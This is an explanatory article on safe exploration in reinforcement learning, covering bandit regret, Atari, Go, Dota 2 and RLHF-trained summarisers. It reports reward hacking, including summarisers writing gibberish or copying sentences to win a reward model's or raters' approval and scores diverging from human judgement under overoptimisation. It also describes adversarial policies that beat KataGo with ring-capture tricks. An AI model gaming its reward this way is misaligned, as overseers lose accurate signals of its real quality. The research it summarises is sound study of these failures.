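# Safe exploration in deployed machine-learning systems: when learning by trial and error is acceptable

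## What exploration is and what it costs

Safe exploration is the research problem of how to let a machine-learning system learn by trial and error while keeping the harm from its errors within a set limit. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The system isn't given the correct actions in advance. It learns how good an action is by taking it, so it will take some bad ones. How much that matters depends on where the system runs. A bad action might lose points in a video game or produce a clumsy paragraph in a program that summarises text, but on a public road it can kill someone.

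The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that a system uses to choose its next action. The reward is the score the system receives for its actions. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game or a delivery run, after which the situation resets. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a user's exchange with a chatbot, whose length depends on what both sides write. Regret is how much less total reward the system earns, over all its decisions, than it would have earned by acting as well as possible from the start.

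### A choice between two actions

Suppose a system faces the same choice between two actions 1,000 times. It knows that the first action always yields a reward of 0.60. It has never tried the second, but experience with similar actions suggests that the second always yields 0.40, with probability 0.8, or always yields 0.80, with probability 0.2. One try will show which. Taking the first action is exploitation, the use of what the system already knows. Taking the second is exploration, which means taking an action that looks worse than the best known one in order to learn about it. The second action looks worse here because its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.48.

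A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. Here it takes the first action 1,000 times, which is the right choice in four cases out of five. In the fifth, the system loses 0.20 at every decision and never corrects the mistake, because rewards from the first action carry no information about the second. The average regret from never exploring is therefore 0.2 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 40.

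Trying every action once at the start can still fail to fix this when rewards are noisy. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives a classic example of a "bandit" (a repeated choice among options with unknown payouts, named after the slot machine). Two actions each pay either 0 or 1 at random, and the system tries each once. If the better action returns 0 and the worse one returns 1, the greedy policy settles on the worse action for good. The worse action's average can fall but stays above zero because it includes that first success, while the better action's average stays at zero because the system never tries it again.

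A longer trial period helps less than one might expect. The chance that the better action returns only zeros shrinks exponentially with the number of initial tries, but the greedy rule can also fail in other ways. An exercise in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) asks students to prove that, for a fixed number of initial tries, the rule abandons an action for good with a probability much larger than the chance of all zeros, and at least proportional to the gap between the two average rewards. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler failure called a decoy. Early data lead the system to a false model of the rewards, and the action that looks best under that model yields just the reward the model predicts. The system therefore keeps collecting data that never contradict its error.

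Greedy behaviour can succeed when circumstances vary enough from one decision to the next, as they do with different visitors to a website, because the variety can provide enough exploration. Banihashem and colleagues cite proofs of near-optimal regret under such conditions. When the choice is among a handful of options without varying circumstances, however, a greedy system typically has a positive probability of getting stuck.

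### The epsilon-greedy rule

The simplest remedy is to add a little randomness. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the system picks an action at random with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the best known action. If epsilon is 0.1 and there are two actions, half of the random choices will be the best known action, so the system takes that action 95% of the time and the other 5%.

In the example above, a system following this rule finds the better action, if there is one, after about 20 decisions. It then keeps exploring, although there is nothing left to learn. If the second action's reward is 0.40, the system still takes that action about 50 times in 1,000 and loses 0.20 each time. The expected regret over all cases is about 10.7, which is well below 40 but far above the 0.16 expected from deliberately trying the second action once and then keeping whichever action proved better.

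The rule also ignores how much worse an action looks than the alternative. In a table in Murphy's overview, with the same epsilon, an action with an estimated reward of 1 against 9 is tried 5% of the time, as is an action with 4.9 against 5.1. Boltzmann exploration, a smoother rule, bases how often it tries an action on the action's estimated reward. In the same table, it tries the near-equal action 45% of the time and the much worse one almost never. Another fault is dithering, in which the system changes course too often to see where an unfamiliar one leads. One fix is to repeat the randomly chosen action for several steps in a row.

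Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, work out the general price. Over T decisions among A actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret of epsilon-greedy is at most of the order of

√(AT/ε) + εT.

The first term is the regret from poor estimates, which falls as the system explores more. The second is the regret from exploration itself, which grows for as long as the system runs. Their sum is smallest when epsilon is proportional to the cube root of A/T, so a system that will run longer should make a smaller share of its choices at random. Regret then grows with the two-thirds power of T.

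A cleverer method brings that down to the square root. For each action, it computes the highest average reward still consistent with the data so far (the upper confidence bound), then takes the action with the highest bound. Actions the system has rarely tried have wide margins of error and therefore high bounds, so it is more likely to choose them. Favouring unfamiliar actions is sensible when the worst possible outcome is a low payment, but in a chemical plant, trying an unfamiliar lever could cause an accident.

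### The price of one try

In the two-action example with 1,000 decisions remaining, trying the second action once lowers the expected reward for that decision by 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12. With probability 0.2, the system learns that the second action yields 0.20 more than the known one and can use it for the other 999 decisions. The expected gain from those decisions is 0.2 × 0.20 × 999 = 39.96, or 39.84 after subtracting the initial loss. The gain is large mainly because so many decisions remain. With only four decisions left, it would be 0.2 × 0.20 × 3 = 0.12, equal to the expected loss from trying the second action.

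If the try also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a further loss, L, the expected loss rises by L/1,000, and exploring is no longer worthwhile once L exceeds about 39,840.

That limit is very large on this scale. The known action earns 600 over all 1,000 decisions, so the accident would have to wipe out the earnings of more than 66 such systems. Even a trap, a state from which the system cannot recover, falls far short of the limit if it affects only the system. A system that can never act again loses at most 999 × 0.80, or about 799. A small risk of ruin is therefore little reason for a game-playing program not to explore. L comes close to the limit only when the harm extends beyond the system's own future earnings, for example to a passenger or a patient. In a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much, L never reaches the limit.

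The figure of 39,840 is sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes that only the first try is dangerous, as it would be if that try showed whether the action was safe. If each of the 999 later uses of the second action carried the same 1-in-1,000 risk, exploring would be worthwhile only for L below about 198. The figure also depends on knowing the odds. If the risk were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the original limit would drop to 3,984. A system explores because it does not know what an action does, so its estimate of the probability of a rare accident is likely to be among its least reliable. Someone must also express L in the same units as the reward, which is awkward when the reward is minutes saved on a journey and the loss is a life.

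### Where and when the tries happen

Training-time exploration happens before release, in a game, a simulator or a laboratory, while live exploration happens after release, on real users or in the real world. A system may learn the same thing from a try in either place, but L can differ by many orders of magnitude, so developers do as much exploration as they can before release. Many released systems are frozen models, meaning that their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change while the model is in use.

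Exploration also differs in whether the training algorithm or the policy itself does it. In exploration across episodes, the training algorithm uses epsilon-greedy or another rule to make the system take unusual actions in some episodes, gathering data to improve the policy's performance in later ones. In exploration within an episode, the policy gathers information to use in that same episode. For example, a delivery robot in an unfamiliar building might check two corridors before choosing one. A frozen model can still explore this way because doing so doesn't require changing its weights.

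Exploration within an episode and exploration across episodes raise different safety problems. Training a policy to maximise the reward of a whole episode already discourages reckless exploration within it, provided that the reward counts the damage. It doesn't discourage reckless exploration across episodes, which gives up reward in the present episode to improve later ones. Most research on safe exploration is best understood as an attempt to reduce that sacrifice. The distinction is less clear for a system that learns continuously and never resets.

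In a deliberately simple model, Banihashem and colleagues found that the exploration users do within their own episodes generally does not add up, over many users, to all the exploration a system needs. Users arrive one after another, and each makes a short series of choices between two options (or skips a turn) after seeing the results of everyone before. Each user does what is best for their own series, which sometimes includes a little experimenting. One application the researchers have in mind is people who try out ways of prompting an AI system and share what worked. With positive probability, users give up on the better option after a limited number of tries, and expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users, however long each series is. Somebody therefore has to explore on purpose, except in special cases. For example, if the payouts are fixed and a user cares only about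 the best of two results, the first user tries both options and finds out which is better.

### When the world changes

So far the payments have stayed the same, but in deployment they often change, as do the situations in which a system has to act. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term distributional shift for a difference between the distribution of situations in training and the distribution in use. Its goal is a system that performs well in use most of the time and recognises when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Recognising bad performance is the harder part. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones, yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers.

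Shift gives a deployed system a reason to keep exploring after it has learned its task. Suppose the second action yielded 0.40 when the system tried it, and a month later it yields 0.80. A system that always takes the first action keeps receiving 0.60 and gets no sign of the change. If the first action had got worse instead, the system would have detected it at once without exploring. An improvement in an action the system doesn't take stays hidden unless somebody tries that action or learns about the change from another source.

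### Safe exploration as a research problem

Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical problems behind accidents in machine learning. It is one of the problems in which the designer has specified the right goal but the system still does damage because it has not yet learned enough. In their example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They aim to prevent "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration", which is the general form of the comparison between L and 39,840.

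"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that a bad action in an Atari game does limited harm, such as losing some score or taking some damage, while in the real world it can destroy the system or leave it in a state it cannot get out of. A robot helicopter, for example, can fly into the ground or damage property. Common exploration methods don't account for this danger. Epsilon-greedy sometimes picks an action at random, and other methods favor untried actions by assuming they will turn out well. Methods that follow one exploratory plan over many steps avoid the aimlessness of random exploration, but they may be more dangerous still, because carrying out a bad plan can do more harm than a few random actions.

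Avoiding danger often takes very little knowledge. Someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. In 2016 engineers mostly supplied such knowledge by hand, for instance with a fixed routine that made a helicopter climb whenever it got too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that it could work for a system running a power grid.

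They described six approaches. All of them rely on some knowledge of danger that the system does not have to gain by causing accidents, and the approaches differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from.

1. Replace average reward as the thing to maximise with a measure that gives rare disasters more weight, such as performance in the worst case.
2. Start from demonstrations by experts, so that the system begins with a decent policy and need not stray far from it.
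3. Explore in a simulator and act more conservatively outside it, where some exploring will probably remain necessary because no simulator captures every complex situation.
4. Let the system explore freely wherever even the worst action does limited or reversible harm, as a small drone can when it is high above the ground.
5. Allow only those tries from which a trusted policy could recover, so that a dive is acceptable if that policy can pull out in time (a trusted policy that takes over near a limit is called a fallback policy).
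6. Have a person check the risky actions, which requires the system to judge well which ones are risky, since it may make too many tries, or make them too fast, for anyone to check them all.

They proposed comparing such methods in a collection of toy environments with hidden pitfalls regular enough for a careful learner to predict and avoid. They also recognised that if each environment has its own peculiar catastrophes, a system may memorise them and learn nothing about danger in general.

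## Game-playing agents: mistakes that cost only computing time

Developers let agents explore most freely in games, because a lost game harms nobody. In the two-action example, this means L is close to zero, and a bad move wastes only computing time. Game agents have therefore explored on a scale that no robot or car could match, which makes them a good test of how much a system can learn from exploration alone.

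### Random moves in Atari games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The network received the last four screen images and estimated the future reward after taking each available action.

At each training step, the agent chose an action by the epsilon-greedy rule, saw the next image and the change in score, and stored both in a memory of the million most recent frames. It then drew a random batch from that memory and adjusted the network so that its estimates fitted the batch better. Because mistakes stayed in memory, the network could learn from the same one many times.

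Epsilon started at 1, so every action was random at first. An untrained network's estimates are worthless, so the agent had nothing to exploit. Epsilon fell linearly to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there for the other nine million. Over the whole run, 14.5% of the agent's actions were random. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016) puts an hour of Atari play at about 200,000 frames, which makes the run about 50 hours per game, or a few times that if the count leaves out the frames the agent skipped. The network outperformed earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

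Mnih and colleagues also replaced every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1, so that the same settings would suit all seven games. As a result, the agent could not tell a large loss from a small one. This may lower its score in a game, but a robot trained this way would receive the same penalty for a scratch as for a fatal collision.

### Noise in AlphaGo Zero's search

An older program, TD-Gammon, had learned backgammon by playing against itself. Mnih and colleagues recount that many researchers thought the method worked only in backgammon, perhaps because the dice kept leading the program into new positions. Go has no dice, so the designers of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, added randomness to its self-play.

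*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which uses a neural network to give each move a probability and estimate who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 search steps. Each step follows a line of play forward from the current position, always choosing the move with the highest score. The score is calculated by adding a bonus to the move's average result so far in the search. The bonus is large if the network gives the move a high probability and the search has seldom tried it. This rule is related to the upper confidence bound. Like any rule that starts from the network's probabilities, it may never try a good move if the network gives that move almost no probability.

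During training, the program therefore mixes random noise into the probabilities at the current position:

P = 0.75p + 0.25η.

Here p is the network's probability for a move and η is that move's share of the noise. Most of the noise goes to a few moves. A move that the network rates at 0.1%, and that receives 40% of the noise, enters the search with a probability of about 10%. If the search shows that the move is bad, the program plays something else, so it never plays most of the bad moves it searches. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program also picks moves at random, with probabilities proportional to how often the search visited them. After that it plays the most visited move. The network then learns to predict both how often the search visited each move and who won.

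AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A larger network played 29 million games over 40 days.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero needed 44 million training games for chess and that, when the researchers evaluated it, it played the move its search had visited most. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program of the same type, likewise includes noise in its search during training games but not in deployment.

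### Self-play and altered games in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each defend a base. In a match of about 45 minutes, OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, chose about 20,000 actions for each player. Occasional random actions are unlikely to uncover a plan that takes minutes to produce results. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways of getting the agent to explore more.

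The training objective gave the agent a small bonus for varying its actions. The agent explored too little when the bonus was too small and acted too randomly to learn well when it was too large. It played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer used. The team also varied the characters on each side, their starting strength and the items they bought.

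One of these changes kept the agents from permanently giving up on attacking Roshan, a powerful creature that waits at a fixed place on the map. Early in training the agents always lost to it, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they would have learned never to go near it. The researchers therefore set Roshan's health randomly between zero and its full value, so that even a weak team could sometimes kill it and discover the reward. Another change, forcing characters to spread out over the map, helped little.

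OpenAI (2019) estimated that its Dota 2 agent gained about 45,000 years of playing experience in ten months. In April 2019, the agent beat the game's reigning world champions 2–0.

Exploration has become much cheaper since then. Projects costing millions of dollars had failed to reach the level of the best humans at Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of the enemy's pieces. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, Ataraxos, that far surpassed that level for a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos still needed 163 million games against itself (Slashdot, *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego*, 2026), more than five times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its longer run. It then beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws.

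### Why the mistakes do no harm

The most obvious reason trial and error is acceptable in games is that mistakes lose only points, so developers need to weigh exploration only against their computing budget.

Games also reset after each episode, so an agent that gets stuck in a trap can start again with the damage undone and keep what it learned. This matters most early in training, when an agent acting at random will find nearly every trap.

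Because a game is software, developers can run thousands of copies at once and use them all to train the same network. What the network learns from a loss in one copy soon improves its play in all of them. Berner and colleagues ran each game at about half its normal speed because a machine could then handle slightly more than twice as many games. OpenAI Five gained about 250 years of experience a day on average. OpenAI warned that such amounts of experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

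For a game-playing agent, the simulator is the real task. AlphaGo Zero trained under the exact rules of Go, and OpenAI Five trained in Dota 2 itself, so neither had to adapt from a simulator to a different environment. Bugs are part of the task too. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier method that learned to exploit design flaws in several Atari games, which still earns points in a game. When the publisher of Dota 2 changed the rules, the OpenAI team could install the new version and continue training, as it did with one update only eight days before the match against the world champions.

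After training, however, the agent will meet opponents that the game program does not contain. The rules stay the same, but a new opponent can steer the game into positions the agent has never had to handle, which is a distributional shift.

### Does enough exploration make an agent reliable?

Even when mistakes use up only computing time, an agent may not be able to eliminate them all through practice, though there is some theoretical reason to expect that it could. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Training should also expose weaknesses that are easy to find, so the agent can correct them.

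Real training falls far short of that ideal. Go has around 10^172 possible states. At about 150 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games passed through some 4 billion positions, many of them presumably repeats. The network has to generalise from these positions to all the others, and the sample is biased because it comes from games between two copies of the same player.

A superhuman agent can still lose. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) came first in all ten weekly standings of an online strategy game while losing about one game in six. OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to see whether anyone could exploit it. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting 3,140 that the human side abandoned, but 29 teams beat it.

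Wang and colleagues ran a harsher test on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, and it too adds noise to its search to help it discover unexpected moves (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). By the time of the test, it had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It couldn't see KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and it used the output to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It started from random weights, which encouraged it to explore for weaknesses, and faced stronger and stronger versions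 of KataGo as it improved.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a hand-written rule against early passing.

The researchers then repeated the attack on the protected version, and the new adversary won in a different way. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of games against the unprotected program at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger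 than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, but its trick was simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

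Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that self-play itself left this weakness despite millions of practice games. An agent whose only opponent is equally strong and reasons in the same way may explore too little, and may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. That would resemble the decoy described earlier, a false model that the system's own data never contradict. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that AlphaZero picks moves at random only near the start of its training games, which limits how much it explores later positions. This may also matter here, because a large ring takes many moves to build.

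### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring trick was already under way. The original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 search steps per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual convolutional network, in case convolutional networks made Go programs misread large groups. They trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

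| Repair | Attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | New trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
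| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each retrained KataGo could beat the attack it had trained on, and new attacks became harder to find. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. But the defenders also needed a lot of computing to find attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

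After training on many rings, KataGo still failed on rings that differed in ways a human would find trivial. This is also evidence against the simplest explanation, that it hadn't seen enough of them. KataGo generalised badly from the rings it trained on, and more exploration helps only as far as the network generalises from it.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or using methods that might discover attacks automatically. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while opponents probe it for weaknesses. That would be easy to justify for a Go program, since it would lose only one game to each successful probe.

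### What the score leaves out

In October 2026 four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 model beat Minecraft without human intervention by killing its final monster, the Ender Dragon. *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (Dent, 2026) reports that the agents shared tips, threats and mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* adds that they died 605 times on the Easy setting and used an estimated $520 worth of computing. If all four played for the full 27 hours, each died on average about once every 11 minutes.

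Most reports of game agents give no such count. They give the finished agent's score, which is a poor measure of how many mistakes it made during training. Suppose that an agent makes 10 million choices on the Atari schedule, that it is next to a wall for one choice in a hundred, and that one of its four actions would then run it into the wall. Even if it never chose that action on purpose, its random choices would run it into the wall about 3,600 times during training, but it would have no collisions in a final test with the randomness switched off.

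## Text summarisers: bad drafts that only raters see

News summaries have no built-in score, unlike games of Go and Dota 2, and simple formulas measure their quality poorly. A program that learns to summarise by trial and error therefore has to get its reward from people. Its bad drafts still do little harm, because nobody relies on them during training, when paid raters read some of them and the rest go unread.

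### Sampling is the exploration

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained to predict how a text continues. Given an article followed by "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), such a model writes a summary one word or part of a word at a time. It draws each piece at random, with probabilities calculated from the text so far, so two runs on the same article usually produce different summaries.

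The system explores through this sampling. The policy is already random, so the developers don't need to add random actions as they would with the epsilon-greedy rule. It usually produces high-probability text and occasionally low-probability text.

For each article, the summarising model (the policy) wrote four summaries, and a hired rater picked the best. The researchers had first asked raters to mark summaries from 1 to 10, but the marks drifted as the summaries changed. The researchers used the raters' choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores summaries. A summary that scores one point more than another should be about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The policy then wrote two million practice summaries, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring ones more probable.

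For the largest summarising runs, the raters made 60,000 choices, so they read at most 240,000 drafts. The reward model scored the other drafts without human review.

### What beta does

A reward model is reliable only for texts similar to those raters have compared. A policy trained only to maximise the model's score will eventually find texts that the model overrates. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy this way on a related task, continuing a story cheerfully, with an automatic classifier in place of the raters. The policy wrote gibberish full of exclamation marks and runs such as "easily easily easily".

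Their remedy was to charge the policy for moving away from the starting model. The reward for writing summary y of article x becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes this summary, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes it. The logarithm, averaged over everything the policy writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. Training therefore maximises the average score minus beta times the divergence.

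Suppose an article has only three possible summaries. The starting model writes a plain one 90% of the time, a better one 9.9% of the time and a strange one 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. People would give the first two the same scores but would give the strange one −2. The best policy under the formula multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

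| Policy | Plain | Better | Strange | Divergence | Average score | Average human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| β = 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.20 | 0.95 | −0.04 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 6.55 | 2.92 | −1.89 |

With beta at 1, the policy writes the better summary more than twice as often as before and still rarely writes the strange one. With beta at 0.25, it writes the strange one almost every time, and the reward model's average score is ten times higher, though people would find the summaries far worse. The results differ because the penalty for always writing the strange summary depends on beta. Raising that summary's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 adds a penalty of beta times the logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9β. This is more than the summary's 3-point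 reward when beta is 1, but only 1.7 points when beta is 0.25.

Ziegler and colleagues set beta to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Those values would be dangerously low in the three-summary example, but a real article has an enormous number of possible summaries, each very improbable, so the policy can change a lot and still produce sensible ones. For some of the other tasks, the researchers chose a target divergence and adjusted beta automatically, raising it by up to 2% per update whenever the policy exceeded the target.

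The penalty also encourages exploration. A policy that settles on one summary per article incurs a larger penalty, because putting all the probability on one text raises the divergence. The penalty therefore partly serves the same purpose as the bonus that OpenAI Five received for varying its actions.

### Copied sentences and a reversed sign

Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the original GPT-2's for 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles, and to human-written summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues were right to find the preference over human summaries worrying, because their model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, and a trivial program that copies the first three sentences beat it on both datasets.

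Copying does keep a summary truthful. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only statements that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the raters had probably also used copying as a quick test of accuracy, and the researchers did not notice this in time to penalise copying. The exploration found what the raters were rewarding, as intended, so more tries would have made the model better at copying.

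The reward model was also subject to distributional shift, because the policy's drafts looked less and less like the drafts the reward model was trained on. The researchers kept sending new drafts to the raters and retrained the reward model 19 times. Raters preferred the resulting summariser to a version trained only on GPT-2's original drafts in roughly two-thirds of comparisons. On the simpler story tasks, collecting new ratings and retraining made no difference.

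The worst accident happened on the cheerful-story task, when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced nonsense, but the error also reversed the sign of the divergence penalty, so the model was trained to get the lowest ratings while still writing natural English. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to halt a run, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

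No reader outside the project relied on any of that text, but it could have upset the raters, who are easy to forget when we say "only raters see it". In the terms of the two-action example, the L that a person bears for a bad draft is small, but slightly higher than the L of a lost game.

### Optimising the score too hard

Stiennon and other OpenAI researchers returned to Reddit posts in 2020 with larger models, about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, and closer checks on the raters' work. They also switched from collecting comparisons continuously to collecting them in batches. This time the model did more than copy. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate people's summaries. The models trained on comparisons also summarised news articles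 nearly as well as human writers, although they had been trained to summarise only Reddit posts.

The team then weakened the penalty to see what would happen. At first, both the raters' judgements and the reward model's scores improved. With further optimisation, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores ran opposite to their preferences. The last two rows of the table above show a small example of this.

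Measuring this curve with people is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model and trained smaller reward models on its choices. The large model's score, treated as the true score, first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and later fell. Larger policies over-optimised about as much as small ones.

One of its experiments complicates the account of beta given so far. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the policy's score from the small reward model but did not measurably raise its true score. The penalty can still limit how far the policy diverges, but a developer might get the same benefit by stopping training early.

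How far is too far depends on how much the raters have said. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for it. The achievable improvement grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. Past the point where K equals log M, extra divergence gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes human judgement a slow way to buy freedom. If every comparison were informative about every prompt, going from 60,000 comparisons to 600,000 would raise log M from 11.0 to 13.3 and the achievable improvement by about 10%.

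The proof assumes that the quality of responses follows a bell curve. The rule closely fitted the results of tests with up to 300,000 comparisons on general chatbot prompts, but a large model again stood in for the human raters. Real raters who mistake copying for accuracy would shift the results away from the rule in ways that such tests can't reveal.

### Training in 2025 and 2026

In recent papers, researchers still train summarisers by sampling and scoring summaries, and still penalise divergence, but largely without human raters. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses a typical version. The policy writes a group of summaries of the same material, and a program scores each one, in this case for topics and length. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from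 each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The update then makes the last two summaries more likely and the first two less likely, with a cap on how much it can change the policy. The training objective also subtracts beta times the policy's divergence from a reference model.

A draft's adjusted score depends only on how it compares with the others in its group. If all the drafts are equally good, every adjusted score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the article, so the method needs sampling to produce some worse drafts.

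Training can produce millions of drafts that no person needs to read. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) used eight summaries per document and a training set of 287,000 news articles, so a single pass would produce about 2.3 million drafts. In *SumRank* (2026), even the finished summaries are for another program, which uses them to rank long documents by relevance. The Reddit posts are now used mainly for testing. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for instance, used them to compare training algorithms at different strengths of the penalty.

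Automatic rewards can miss faults too. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a summariser of job advertisements for a search engine. Its reward combined another model's score with a penalty for length. The reward model had learned from English advertisements, and the summariser's instructions were also in English, so the summariser tended to write in English even when the advertisement was in another language. An applicant might find this irritating, but it is easy to notice, unlike some faults that a reward model passes on.

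Some designers now build a safeguard into the reward. *ReSum* (2026) trains a model to summarise its own reasoning as it works, and adds a bonus of 0.2 for each unprompted summary, even when the final answer is wrong. A model could get that bonus by summarising needlessly. To prevent the model from learning to summarise at the expense of its answers, the algorithm also compares attempts that contain summaries with attempts that don't.

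### Apple's news alerts

The argument that this exploration does little harm depends on its taking place before release. A released summariser's errors reach readers. Late in 2024 Apple gave newer iPhones a feature that condensed notifications, including alerts from news apps. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2024) said he believed the summaries came from a model of about 3 billion parameters running on the phone. No editor checked them before they were shown.

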